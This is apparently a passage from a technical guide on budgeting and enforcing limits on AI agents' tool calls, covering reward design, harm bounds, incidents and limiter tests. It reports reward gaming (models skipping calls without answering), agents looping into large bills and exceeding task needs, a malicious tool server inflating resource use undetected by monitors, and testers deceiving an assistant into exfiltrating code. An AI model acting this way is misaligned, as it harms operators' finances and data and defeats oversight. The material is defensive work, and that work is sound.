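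$R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 for correctly placed tags. $R_{\text{length}}$ is 0 unless the output is too long, when it falls towards −1. The efficiency reward $R_{\text{tool}}$ is 0 for a wrong answer. For a correct run that used $u$ of $B$ searches, it is

$$R_{\text{tool}} = \frac{B-u}{B}\left(1 - \frac{u-u_{\min}}{u_{\max}-u_{\min}+\xi}\right)$$

where $u_{\min}$ and $u_{\max}$ are the fewest and most searches in any correct run of the group, and $\xi$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The first factor rewards unused calls. The second compares the run with other correct runs on the same question.

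The weight $\gamma$ is 0.3 times the share of the group's runs that are correct. Suppose the limit is 5 searches, and three of five runs are correct, using 1, 2 and 4 searches. Then $\gamma = 0.3 \times 3/5 = 0.18$. If the tags are correct and the lengths are normal, the rewards are as follows.

| Run | Unused share | Comparison | $R_{\text{tool}}$ | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1 search | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.794 |
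| Correct, 2 searches | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.4 | 0.722 |
| Correct, 4 searches | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.650 |
| Each wrong run | – | – | 0 | 0.150 |

The mean is 0.493, so training still reinforces the correct run with four searches, but less than the shorter ones. On an easy question that all five runs get right, the weight rises to 0.3. The longest run then falls below the mean, so training makes it less likely even though its answer was correct. On a hard question with one correct run, the weight drops to 0.06 and accuracy determines nearly all of the reward.

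On the question set 2WikiMultiHopQA, Qwen3-4B scored higher with this sliding weight (0.375) than with the weight fixed at 0.3 (0.354) or with no efficiency reward (0.348).

### How well AnySearch works

Sun and colleagues tested three models on the seven question sets that Jin and colleagues had used, with a limit of five searches. The table gives average exact-match scores. BATS is the prompting method with a visible count, applied here to the untrained model.

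| Model | BATS | Best other trained agent | AnySearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.227 | 0.403 | 0.431 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.264 | 0.424 | 0.448 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.204 | 0.383 | 0.407 |

Prompting alone performed poorly on these small models. With Qwen2.5-7B, it scored below the 0.304 that Jin and colleagues got from a single round of search results.

The lead over other trained agents is modest. In 2025, Jin and colleagues reported a score of 0.431 for Search-R1 when they trained it from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with PPO, and 0.396 when they used the instruction-tuned version with GRPO, the combination Sun and colleagues used. The starting model and the algorithm therefore made about as much difference as the training on limits.

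The saving in searches is clearer. On HotpotQA with Qwen2.5-7B, AnySearch gave 0.338 correct answers per search, compared with 0.215 for Search-R1. Dividing each agent's accuracy by its figure gives an average of about 1.2 searches per question for AnySearch and 1.7 for Search-R1.

AnySearch also kept working at limits of 6 to 8, which its training did not include. On Bamboogle, its accuracy rose from about 0.40 at a limit of 5 to 0.42 at 8, while Search-R1 stayed around 0.37. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so the rise is just two or three more correct answers.

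The agent that Sun and colleagues trained does not generally search more when its limit is higher. On HotpotQA, the average falls from 1.27 searches at a limit of 4 to 1.12 at a limit of 6. Over three models and four sets of multi-step questions, it falls in 11 of 12 cases. These figures contradict their conclusion that the agent searches in proportion to its limit, although an average can hide extra searches on hard questions.

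Sun and colleagues also conclude that the model has learned to track its remaining calls internally, because restoring the display after training brought no gain. That is possible, but the model could also be counting its earlier searches, which are still in its input, and counting to five is easy. A developer whose harness already keeps a count would probably train with the display and leave it on. They did not test this. They removed the display either during training or only afterwards, and removing it afterwards lowered accuracy.

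The training took 328 GPU-hours, about the same as one Search-R1 run, but Search-R1 would need a separate run for each limit. All this evidence comes from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, one search tool and a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The questions took little more than one search on average. It is unknown whether the method can teach a model to divide calls among several tools, or to pace itself through a task with a hundred calls.

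### Rewards for fewer calls

Other methods reward the model for making few calls without giving it a limit. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, multiply the reward for a correct answer by an efficiency factor. If a run makes $m$ calls and the shortest correct run found so far made $n \ge 1$, the factor in the GRPO version of their method, OTC-PO, simplifies to

$$r_{\text{tool}} = \sin\left(\frac{\pi m}{m+n}\right)$$

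With $n = 1$, correct runs of 1, 2 and 4 calls receive rewards of 1, 0.87 and 0.59, and wrong answers receive 0. When Wang and colleagues added the two rewards instead of multiplying them, the model learned to get the efficiency reward by making fewer calls without answering correctly. AnySearch also adds its rewards, but avoids this problem by setting the efficiency reward to zero for wrong answers.

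With the PPO version and Qwen2.5-7B, the average number of searches on the question set NQ fell from 3.28 to 1.04, while accuracy fell only slightly, from 0.449 to 0.446. The 3B model's accuracy fell more, from 0.403 to 0.355. *AdaTIR* (2026) cites a 14.2% relative drop in accuracy for OTC-PO on competition mathematics. This matches the fall from 23.3% to 20.0% in Wang and colleagues' results, a difference of one problem out of 30.

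A more serious failure appeared when Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, retrained OTC-PO on a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B. After step 300, the model made 0.01 calls per run. One lucky correct answer without a call sets $n$ to zero, and every later run on that question loses reward for calling a tool. Once no run in a group calls a tool, comparing the runs can no longer favour calling one. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) also warns that harsh efficiency penalties can destabilise training.

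*Reinforced Internal-External Knowledge Synergistic Reasoning for Efficient Adaptive Search Agent* (Huang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) counters this tendency in two ways. A wrong answer earns a small reward if the model searched. Half of the training questions are ones the model can sometimes answer from memory, and half are ones it can't, because a model trained only on easy questions would learn never to search. Qwen2.5-3B trained with this method, called IKEA, reached an average accuracy of 48.4% with an average of 1.07 searches, compared with 45.9% and 1.64 searches when trained with Search-R1.

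Before training, Ye and colleagues use a judge model to reduce a known successful run of each task to its essential steps. The number of these steps becomes the task's reference for comparison. The reward counts repeated calls twice and penalizes the agent for evidence it never found. A tag in the prompt sets the effort to low or high, which changes the penalty for each call.

They tested Qwen3.5-9B on 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web search, page reading, Python and local files.

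| Version | Tasks solved | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40.2% | 8.3 |
| Untrained, limit stated in the prompt | 35.4% | 8.5 |
| Trained, low effort | 39.8% | 3.4 |
| Trained, high effort | 43.8% | 4.4 |

More than half of the saving at low effort came from runs that used to hit the cap of 20 calls, and nearly all of those runs had failed. The method offers two settings rather than a numeric limit, and it counts calls to the four tools together. A product with per-tool limits would therefore still need a counter in the harness.

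### Rationing an expensive model

The costly call can also be to a stronger language model. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Agentic Routing via Boundary-Guided Training*, trained a small router to choose between GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 at every step of a task.

The team first ran each training task five times with only the cheap model and five times with only the expensive one. These two extremes are the boundaries in the method's name. The results show whether a task is easy, needs the expensive model or is too hard for both. For tasks that need the expensive model, the team sampled runs with different mixtures of the two models and kept the cheapest successful run as an example for supervised training.

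Reinforcement learning then refined the router, with a reward for success minus a weighted cost. If every run in a group fails, ordinary GRPO reinforces the cheapest failure, and the router drifts towards never using the expensive model. Zhang, Xia and colleagues therefore replaced the group mean with a stricter standard:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \max(\mu, r^*)}{\sigma}$$

Here $r^*$ is the reward of the example run. A cheap failure no longer looks good when the example succeeded.

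The router was tested with a cap on GPT-4.1 calls, and the prompt at every turn included how many calls were left. The success rates below are for household tasks in ALFWorld, where GPT-4.1 mini alone solved 40.0% and GPT-4.1 alone solved 63.5%.

| Router | Cap of 5 | Cap of 10 | Cap of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with a low cost weight | 48.0% | 54.5% | 60.0% |
| Trained with a high cost weight | 54.2% | 56.6% | 55.5% |
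| GPT-4.1 first, until the cap | 49.5% | 51.0% | 54.5% |

The thrifty router did best at a cap of 5, but at 15 it left 45% of its allowance unused and did worse than the other router. Each had learned a fixed standard for when an expensive call was worthwhile and applied it regardless of the count in the prompt. Zhang, Xia and colleagues suggest training future routers to take the remaining budget into account. The rule in the last row needs no training and performs close enough to the trained routers to be worth trying first.

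### Why an efficiency reward discourages checking

Suppose one search finds an answer that is right 90% of the time, and a second search to check it raises that to 98%. Under AnySearch's reward with a limit of 5, if a group contains correct runs of both kinds, they earn efficiency rewards of 0.8 and 0. The weight is about 0.28. Leaving out the format reward, which is the same for both, the expected rewards are roughly

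$$0.90 \times (0.5 + 0.28 \times 0.8) \approx 0.65 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.98 \times 0.5 = 0.49$$

Training therefore favours skipping the check, even though the check would prevent four out of five errors. Withholding the efficiency reward from wrong answers doesn't solve this, because an unchecked answer is usually right.

Sun and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing AnySearch with a version trained without the efficiency reward. On 41 of roughly 12,600 questions, AnySearch stopped with searches left and answered incorrectly, while the other version answered correctly. AnySearch correctly answered 417 questions that the other version missed. This is reassuring for trivia questions, but the test scores only the final answer, so a lucky guess scores the same as a confirmed answer.

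Other results suggest that making fewer calls can lower accuracy. On the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions that Qwen2.5-3B couldn't answer from memory, Huang and colleagues' method cut searches from 2.0 to 1.2, but accuracy was 20.7%, compared with 26.6% for Search-R1. This loss didn't show in the average over all sets because the model did better on easy questions. In Ye and colleagues' GAIA test, the judge model classed 21% of the calls removed at low effort as necessary, or about one per task. By contrast, *MiroThinker* (2025) describes a research agent whose runs grew longer during reinforcement learning and included more validation of intermediate results. Its accuracy rose by 8 to 10 points on average.

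For the shop's agent, the check might be to look up whether an order has shipped before cancelling it. Most orders that customers want to cancel haven't shipped, so a run that skips the lookup usually succeeds and gets a higher reward. The developer can score any cancellation without a lookup as a failure and leave that lookup out of the efficiency count. The harness should also block `cancel_order` until `find_orders` has returned the order in the same run, in case the model has learned to skip the lookup anyway.

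## What a limit on calls can and cannot control

Training can make a bad call less likely, but a trained model may still make one, even repeatedly. An enforced limit works regardless of what the model has learned. The harness only compares the number of calls with the limit, so the result is the same whether the model is confused, has been misled by a web page or is pursuing a goal its developer never intended, and nobody has to find out which. The weakness is that the limit restricts only how often the model calls a tool.

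### The most harm a run can do

Let $h_i$ be the worst harm that one call to tool $i$ can do, measured in money, and let $b_i$ again be the limit on that tool. The total harm $H$ of a run is then at most

$$H \le \sum_{i=1}^{K} b_i h_i$$

Suppose the shop's agent can search the web, read customer records and issue refunds of up to $50. The shop estimates that exposing one customer's record would cost it $10.

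| Tool | Limit per run | Worst harm of one call | Most harm per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_web` | 10 | $0.01 (the search fee) | $0.10 |
| `read_customer` | 5 | $10 | $50 |
| `refund` | 2 | $50 | $100 |

One run can therefore cost the shop at most $150.10. This figure is pessimistic because it assumes that every permitted call causes the largest possible loss. A developer can lower it by reducing either the number of calls allowed or the maximum loss per call. For example, allowing one refund of $50 or two of $25 would bring the refund row down to $50.

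With 10,000 runs a day, the same limits allow about $1.5 million of daily harm, $1 million of it in refunds. The runs could all go wrong at once because they use the same model and prompt. If the model misreads a new returns policy, it will probably do so in every conversation.

The shop therefore needs daily limits as well as limits per run. If $N$ is the number of runs in a day and $D_i$ the daily limit for tool $i$, the daily harm is at most

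$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \min(N b_i, D_i)\, h_i$$

A limit of 200 refunds a day reduces the refund part from $1 million to $10,000. It also lets someone use up the day's allowance by getting two refunds in each of 100 conversations, so that honest customers have to wait. A limit per customer makes that harder.

Reading customer records is now the largest risk, at up to 50,000 reads and $500,000 a day. A much lower limit would stop the agent from helping real customers, so a permission works better. If the database returns only the record of the customer who has logged in, the agent can't show one customer's record to another, and $h_i$ for this tool falls to almost nothing. The daily total then falls to about $11,000, including $1,000 for searches.

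### A loop that cost $50,000

A financial company had an agent reconcile anomalies in its accounts, with permission to read and write its billing databases. When the agent reached a corrupted empty value, the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to force a correction and made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour. The loop, which involved no attacker, cost about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions. Churchill (2026) retells the case in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security firm Mandiant.

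The average call cost about $3.33, which gives a rough idea of what different limits would have saved.

| Control | Most calls in one hour | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15,000 | $50,000 |
| One call per second, after a first burst of 3 | 3,603 | $12,000 |
| 500 calls per hour | 500 | $1,670 |
| 200 calls in total | 200 | $670 |

The second row is a *rate limit*, which restricts calls per unit of time. Microsoft's *Rate Limiting*, a tutorial on policies for agents, describes a common kind called a token bucket (these tokens have nothing to do with pieces of text). The bucket holds up to $C$ tokens, each call takes one, and new ones arrive at a rate of $\rho$ per second. In $t$ seconds, the agent can make at most

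$$C + \rho t$$

calls. This grows without end, so a rate limit slows a loop down but never stops it. At one call per second, the accounting agent would have needed more than four hours to make its 15,000 calls, which gives someone a chance to notice. Microsoft recommends a total cap as a safety net and a rate limit to keep the load steady. Its `max_tool_calls` setting for the total cap is only a number in a policy file, however, and the developer's program has to read it and enforce it.

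The third row follows an example rule from PolicyLayer, a company that sells a proxy for agents' tool calls. PolicyLayer describes the rule as a total cap for the session, but the rule's counter has a one-hour window. If the count restarts with each window, the rule allows 12,000 calls a day.

Churchill argues for a hard limit that the harness checks before each paid action, and a rule that the agent stops and asks for help when it can't resolve an error. The limit would have prevented most of the bill only if it counted the right calls. According to Churchill, each attempted correction triggered a burst of paid calls. If most of them went to a language model or some other service, a limit on the formatting tool alone might have left the loop running. The safest choice is one limit on all paid calls, including calls to the model. The count also has to carry over if the job restarts.

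No limit in the table would have fully protected the live transactions, because even 200 writes can do a lot of damage in a billing database. Churchill points out that the agent could have proposed corrections for a person or a second check to apply. That would have stopped the loop from changing live data even with no limit on calls.

### Tools that run up costs on purpose

An attacker can also trigger a loop so that the victim pays for useless computation. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, ranks "unbounded consumption" sixth in its 2026 list for language models, according to Capstone Technologies Group's *AI Agents Trigger Runaway Costs for Enterprises Running Automated Workflows*.

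Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, measured how much a malicious tool server can increase an agent's resource use. They tested six models in a simulator on questions that need a single tool. Mistral Large had the largest increase, from an average of 87 tokens per question to 57,255, or 658 times as many. The smallest increase was 65-fold. Energy use rose by a factor of 100 to 560, and other work on the same machines ran at about half its normal speed.

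In 76–96% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions, the attack raised the cost and the agent still completed the task. Without an attack, the same models completed 84–100% of tasks. A developer who checks only the final answers would therefore see little sign of the attack.

Zhou and colleagues also tested several defences. One filter flagged text that a language model finds improbable, but the malicious tool's text was well within the normal range. Asking the model whether its own behaviour looked suspicious caught less than 3% of the attacks, as did two safety models given the full record of the run. Each step looked like part of the task, and nothing in the text was offensive or dangerous.

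Caps on tokens and tool calls limited how much the attack could consume, although they did not detect it and it usually used up the whole allowance. Every defence that relied on judging intentions failed here, so this result is good evidence for controls that need no such judgement.

A cap on calls is weak by itself if each call can be very long. Zhou and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 tokens per output, so six calls, one per output, could use up to 98,304 tokens, more than any model averaged under attack. With a limit of 500 tokens per output, six calls could use at most 3,000. Zhou and colleagues recommend that future defences compare an agent's behaviour with what is normal for the task. With such a comparison, a question that usually takes 87 tokens should trigger a warning long before it reaches 57,000.

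### Where the bound fails

The bound assumes that $h_i$ is small enough for a few calls to be tolerable, but for some tools one call is already too many. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a security test, taken from Mandiant's report, of an assistant that managed a company's code. The testers convinced the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised exercise and gave it access to an outside GitHub account. GitHub was on the company's list of approved sites, so the assistant copied sensitive code and sent it to that account. This takes only a handful of calls of a kind the assistant made every day, so no practical limit would have blocked them.

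In an intrusion that Mandiant investigated, a coding assistant recommended a software package that an attacker had poisoned. After the installation, the attacker used the developer's session to release a worm that spread through about 100 of the company's code repositories. A counter would have recorded only one installation, because the worm spread without using the assistant's tools.

A general code runner also undermines the bound, because it can do the work of other tools. Suppose the shop limits `send_email` to one call per run but also offers `run_python`. If a script can reach the mail server and read its password, it can send 1,000 emails without calling `send_email`. Counting nested calls doesn't help, since the script makes none. The harm that one call to `run_python` can do is then limited only by what the machine running it can reach. The developer should give that machine no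 passwords and no network access except to the harness, so that a script can affect the outside world only through functions that the harness counts.

Ordinary tools can also substitute for each other. An agent that has used its two refunds may still be able to issue store credit or send a free replacement. The shop can prevent this by setting one dollar limit that all three tools share.

Some effects continue after the call that caused them. Cross (2026) describes an example in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*. In May 2026, an agent with access to Amazon's cloud service was asked to scan DN42, a network run by hobbyists. It started five machines with 48 processors each, so a limit of five launches would not have stopped it. A rented server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. The bill reached $6,531 within 24 hours, and Amazon later reduced it to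 $1,894.

For a tool that launches machines billed by the hour, the worst harm of one call is the hourly price times the longest time the machine can run. If a small machine costs 10 cents an hour and shuts down automatically after eight hours, five launches cost at most $4. If the agent can choose any size and nothing shuts the machine down, the worst harm of one launch has no upper bound, and neither does the total for five. The same problem arises with a call that schedules a daily email or writes a file that starts another agent.

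Harm can also depend on what several calls do together. A web search looks harmless at one cent, but if the agent has read a customer's record, it can put the customer's address in the query and reveal it to an outsider. So $h_i$ has to cover the worst that a call can do after any of the other permitted calls. Even then, the sum of the harms can be too low. If 10,000 runs each make five permitted searches in the same minute, the 50,000 searches may crash a service that a single run would hardly affect.

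Several agents can also run up a bill that none of them would reach alone. Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* describes four agents that messaged each other for eleven days at a cost of $47,000. The team found out only from the monthly invoice. The story is third-hand and its details are uncertain, but the mechanism is plausible. If each message starts a new run, a per-run limit never takes effect, so the agents need a shared budget that carries over between messages.

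Even an imperfect shared budget would help. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets*, the documentation for a gateway between agents and models, describes a spending cap per session, with $5 as its example. The counters that track spending expire after an hour by default. Even if the four agents had received a new $5 every hour for eleven days, they could have spent only about $1,320, provided they all used the same session.

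### Limits beside other safeguards

Each of these failures calls for a different safeguard, and the other safeguards have gaps that a limit can fill.

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on calls | Repetition of a counted call | One harmful call, and effects outside the counted tools |
| Permissions | Actions the agent never needs | Misuse of actions it does need |
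| Human approval | A harmful call that a person recognises | Calls that a person approves without reading them |
| Spending cap | Expensive calls of any kind | Damage without a price, and charges that arrive late |
| Rate limit | Sudden bursts | Slow loops and single harmful calls |
| Detection of repeated calls | Simple loops, after only a few calls | Loops in which the arguments change |

Permissions are the best protection against a single harmful call, because they prevent it entirely. For agents that review code, Google Cloud recommends short-lived credentials that work only for the repository and branch under review. An attacker who takes over such an agent can't use it to change the company's other code. In the GitHub test, such a credential would have limited the theft to one repository, and a rule that approved particular accounts instead of the whole site would have blocked the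 copy. But the shop's agent needs permission to issue refunds, and that permission doesn't limit how many it issues.

Human approval works for dangerous actions that the agent needs only occasionally, but it works badly when there is too much to approve. If each of the shop's 10,000 daily runs needed one approval and each approval took a person ten seconds, the work would take almost 28 hours a day. In an analysis of agents in banking, Deloitte warns that staff may begin to rubber-stamp an agent's output, especially in high-volume work. A limit on calls can reduce the number of requests. The shop could let the agent issue one small refund per run by itself and send any further refund to a person, who would then see mostly unusual cases.

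A spending cap covers even the tools a developer forgot to limit, provided it actually stops the spending. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes an Australian consultant who had set a budget of about $7 on his Google Cloud account. Overnight, an attacker used a forgotten key from a published project to make more than 60,000 requests. The bill came to about $18,000, despite a separate spending cap of $1,400. A developer should therefore check whether a budget setting blocks requests or only sends a warning, and how quickly it takes effect.

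Delays in spending alerts matter even when nobody has stolen anything. InfoQ (2026) explains that Amazon's log records the launch of a machine within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data a day later. By the time a spending alert reached the operator of the DN42 agent, most of the $6,531 could already have been spent. An alert on the launch would have come early enough to shut the machines down.

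Before each model call, LiteLLM checks how much money has already been spent, which is much faster. Like Anthropic's session budgets, it can still overshoot. In LiteLLM's own example, spending reaches $5.0032 under a $5.00 cap. The excess could be much larger if an agent sends 50 expensive calls in parallel before the cost of the first is known.

Stolen keys are another reason to put a cap on the account itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes attacks in which criminals use stolen credentials to run models at the victim's expense, with losses of hundreds of thousands of dollars. These calls go straight to the provider and bypass the agent's own counter.

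Detecting repeated calls can stop a loop long before it reaches a limit. JumpCloud's *The Recursive Loop Trap in AI Agents* recommends a monitor that halts the agent when it finds identical consecutive calls or repetitive reasoning. A check for identical consecutive calls misses an agent that changes one character in each attempt or alternates between two calls. The accounting agent was trying out corrections, so its arguments may well have changed each time. A count of consecutive failures would have been more useful because it doesn't depend on the arguments. After three failures in a row, the harness could have switched off the formatting tool and alerted a person.

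A rule against repeated calls can also block reasonable ones. For example, an agent waiting for a long computation may make the same call every minute to check its status. The developer can exempt these status checks from the rule and give them a high limit.

### Long tasks and stops halfway

The most serious objection to limits is that some useful tasks need many calls. An agent that moves 7,500 customer records to a new system, with one read and one write for each, makes 15,000 calls without doing anything wrong, and the accounting agent made the same number in its loop. Any limit high enough for the migration would also have allowed the $50,000 bill.

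A limit can do harm by stopping an agent partway through a task. Suppose a shop's agent moves stock between two warehouses whose systems belong to different companies. It has to call `remove_stock` for 40 lamps in Porto and then `add_stock` for 40 lamps in Lisbon. If it reaches its limit between the two calls, neither system lists the lamps. The shop may stop selling lamps it still has, and a later agent may order more. If an agent takes the shop's website offline for maintenance and then reaches its limit, the site stays offline until somebody notices.

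Developers can avoid most of this harm by choosing where a run may stop. A *checkpoint* is a point at which all systems agree with each other and the harness has saved a list of what is done. In the warehouse example, there is a checkpoint after each complete transfer. If a transfer needs $k$ calls and the harness keeps $r$ calls in reserve, it should start the next transfer only if

$$b - u \ge k + r$$

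where $b$ is the limit and $u$ the number of calls used so far. With a shared limit of 50 calls, two calls per transfer and a reserve of four, the agent can complete 23 transfers. It then has four calls left. If `add_stock` fails during the last transfer, the agent can use one of them to try again and another to put the lamps back into Porto's records. The other two are for saving the list of finished transfers and notifying a person.

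The harness has to enforce the reserve, because a model in a loop would spend those calls on more attempts. It can do this by removing every tool except those needed for the final steps, much as Search-R1's code switches off searching for the last answer. A tool that restores a safe state, such as one that brings the website back online, should have its own allowance that other calls can't use up. JumpCloud likewise advises that an interrupted agent should alert the user, log the error and return the system to a stable state.

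Checkpoints also let an agent request more calls. When the agent reaches its limit, it pauses while a person or a fixed rule decides whether to grant an extension. The total remains bounded if both the number and size of extensions are limited. For example, a run with an initial limit of 200 calls and at most three extensions of 100 calls each cannot exceed 500 calls.

The harness should write the figures in the request, since a model that is stuck may mistakenly report that it has nearly finished. After 200 calls, the accounting agent's request might have shown no corrected records and a long series of failed calls to the same tool. The migration's request would show 100 finished records and no errors. A person reading the requests could easily tell them apart, even though the number of calls is the same.

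The remaining 7,400 records in the migration need 14,800 calls. Extensions of 100 calls would require 148 approvals, and the person approving them would soon stop reading the requests. After a good first checkpoint, it makes more sense to approve the rest of the job at once, with a 10% margin that brings the allowance to 16,280 calls.

With an allowance of that size, another expensive loop could go unnoticed, so the harness should also limit the attempts on each record. If the limit is three, the agent can try a corrupted record only three times before the harness puts it on a list for a person to examine. The agent then continues with the next record.

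## Choosing the numbers and testing them

A limit that is too low cuts off useful runs, and one that is too high lets a stuck agent keep calling the tool. The developer can use a log of test runs to choose a number in between.

### A procedure for choosing limits

1. Make a safe copy of the environment, in which no call can charge a card or email a customer. Write a program that checks whether each task succeeded.
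2. Run a representative set of tasks, 200 if possible, under a limit so generous that successful runs hardly ever reach it. Put a spending cap on the whole test.
3. For each run, record the calls to each tool, whether the run succeeded and what ended it.
4. Limit each read-only tool to a number near a high percentile of the successful runs, then check what the last few calls cost.
5. Limit each state-changing tool to the number of calls the task requires, whatever the log contains.
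6. Reserve one output for the answer, after the last permitted call.
7. Run the same tasks again with the limits switched on and stated in the prompt.

A faulty checking program in step 1 would spoil every later step. Szot and colleagues guard against this by writing a solver program for each generated task. They keep a task only if the checker rejects the untouched database and accepts it after the solver has run. They also fill the database with unrelated records. A developer should do the same, because an agent needs fewer calls to find an order among five than among 5,000.

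Step 3 separates successes from failures because the number of tool calls can differ widely between them. On the everyday web tasks in *ClawBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 64 tool calls in successful runs and 120 in failed ones. For Gemini 3 Flash, the medians were 45 and 74.

Percentiles don't work for state-changing tools. Suppose that in ten of the test runs, the shop's agent cancelled two orders when the customer had asked to cancel one. A limit of two would permit all ten errors. Each extra call allowed also increases the maximum harm a run can do. *ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) derives the limits for all its tools from the task. A checking program works out the smallest number of calls that solves the task, and the limit is that number plus two. A margin like this leaves room for a mistaken lookup, but a payment tool should have no margin.

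### A worked example with 200 runs

The following log is invented. The shop's agent answers customers' technical questions by searching manufacturers' websites, and the test allows 40 searches per run.

| Searches used | Runs | Successful | Failed | Total searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 50 | 44 | 6 | 75 |
| 3–5 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 240 |
| 6–10 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| 11–20 | 22 | 12 | 10 | 330 |
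| 21–39 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 335 |
| 40, still searching | 16 | 0 | 16 | 640 |
| All | 200 | 140 | 60 | 1,920 |

Suppose each search costs 5 cents, including the tokens for reading the result, and the rest of a run costs 10 cents. To estimate the effect of a lower limit, the developer assumes that every run that used more searches than that limit would have been cut off and failed. With a limit of 5, for example, the 110 runs in the first two rows finish as before. The other 90 stop after five searches each, for a total of $75 + 240 + 90 \times 5 = 765$ searches.

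| Limit | Tasks completed | Runs cut off | Total cost | Cost of each additional success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94 | 90 | $58.25 | – |
| 10 | 124 | 50 | $75.75 | $0.58 |
| 20 | 136 | 28 | $95.25 | $1.63 |
| 40 | 140 | 16 | $116.00 | $5.19 |

If $C(b)$ is the total cost and $S(b)$ the number of completed tasks at limit $b$, the last column is

$$\frac{C(b_2) - C(b_1)}{S(b_2) - S(b_1)}$$

Raising the limit from 10 to 20 searches costs $19.50 more and completes 12 more tasks, or $1.63 per extra task. The average cost per completed task rises only from 61 to 70 cents, so it understates the cost of those extra tasks. If an employee has to answer each failed question at a cost of $3, a limit of 20 is the best of the four, because the four additional tasks completed above that limit cost more than $3 each.

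Basing the limit on the average number of searches would have led to a worse choice. The 140 successful runs used 5.4 searches on average, but a limit of 5 would have been too low for 46 of them, almost a third. The average over all runs is 9.6, but the 16 stuck runs account for a third of those searches. If the test had allowed 80 searches per run and the stuck runs had used all 80, the average would have risen to 12.8 with no additional successes.

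To choose a token budget, Anthropic recommends running a sample of tasks without one and starting from the 99th percentile of their token use. For an enforced limit on calls, the percentile should come from the successful runs only. The 95th percentile of the successful runs is 16 searches and the 99th is 25, so 20 is a reasonable starting point. The 95th percentile of all 200 runs is 40, which is just the limit set for the test.

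Several limits together can cut off more runs than any one of them alone. If an agent has four read-only tools and each tool's limit is set at the 95th percentile of its use in successful runs, up to 20% of those runs could exceed at least one limit. The developer should therefore count how many successful runs fit within all the limits at once.

### Why the second run is necessary

The figures for lower limits are estimates from runs that had 40 searches available. *OfficeTown* (2026) calculates scores at five turn limits in much the same way, and labels them as summaries of existing runs rather than reruns stopped at each limit. Actual runs at the lower limits could score differently, because an agent may change its behaviour when it knows the limit, as it did with the Budget Tracker, or may still give a correct answer after the harness cuts off its search.

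*Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* tested limits on tool calls. The agent knew its limit, received a warning after using about 80% of it and had to answer when its calls ran out. With a limit of 10, it ran out on 118 of 258 questions. If all of those answers had been wrong, accuracy could not have exceeded 54.3%. It was 63.6%, so at least 24 of the forced answers were right. Reserving an output for the answer makes these successes possible.

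The log also can't show that long searches cause failure. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), GPT-5.1 answered questions using a chemistry simulator. It was right in about half of the runs that took 5 to 11 steps but in only one of the 11 that took 20 or more, and all six runs that reached the 24-step limit were wrong. This is probably partly because harder questions take more steps and are more often answered wrong. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that, for every coding agent it examined, failed runs were 14 to 112% longer than successful ones. But among different agents attempting the same task, those that succeeded took about 10% more steps than those that failed.

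Rerunning a test at three limits is often enough to find where raising the limit stops helping much. *EpiBench* (2026), which tests agents on research tasks, tried limits of 5, 10 and 15 tool calls. Success rose between 5 and 10 calls and hardly changed after that.

Small differences between limits take more runs to confirm. In the invented example, limits of 10 and 20 give success rates of 62% and 68%. With 200 different tasks at each limit, the standard error of that difference is almost five points, so chance could easily produce it. Using the same tasks at both limits reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. When Xu and colleagues repeated some of their runs unchanged, the results disagreed in 12.1% of cases. Running each task three to five times per limit is sensible when two limits perform similarly.

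### Testing the interface and the limiter

Most faults in a limiter appear only at the limit, which a model may rarely reach in a test. The developer can replace the model with a short script that writes prepared calls, so that the tests repeat exactly and cost almost nothing. The developer should also replace the search tool with a stand-in that keeps its own list of the requests it receives. If the harness's count of searches differs from the stand-in's, the harness is wrong.

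The tests below assume a limit of three searches per run, shared with sub-agents. They also assume that the limiter counts failed calls and lets the run continue after refusing a call.

| Test | Expected log entry | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed call: leave out the closing tag | `malformed` with the raw text; one turn used, no search counted | The log marks the run as finished, or the user receives raw tags |
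| Parallel requests: after two searches, request A, B and C at once | A `run`; B and C `limit_reached`; count 3 | The stand-in receives B or C, or the count reaches 5 |
| Failed call: switch off the search service | `failed` with the reason; count up by 1 | The count stays the same, or a retry by the harness adds a second call |
| Nested calls: run a script that loops over ten searches | Three `run` entries that name the script as caller, one `limit_reached`, then an exception | Ten requests arrive, or the script prints a partial result as complete |
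| Resumed conversation: pause after two searches, shorten the history, restart the server and resume the run | The first new search raises the count from 2 to 3 | The count starts again from 0 |
| Sub-agents: the main agent searches once and two sub-agents twice each | Five requests under one run identifier; three `run`, two `limit_reached` | All five run, or each sub-agent has its own count |
| No calls left: ask a question that needs five searches | `limit_reached`, then an answer that names what is missing | The run has no answer, or the answer contains facts that no result supports |

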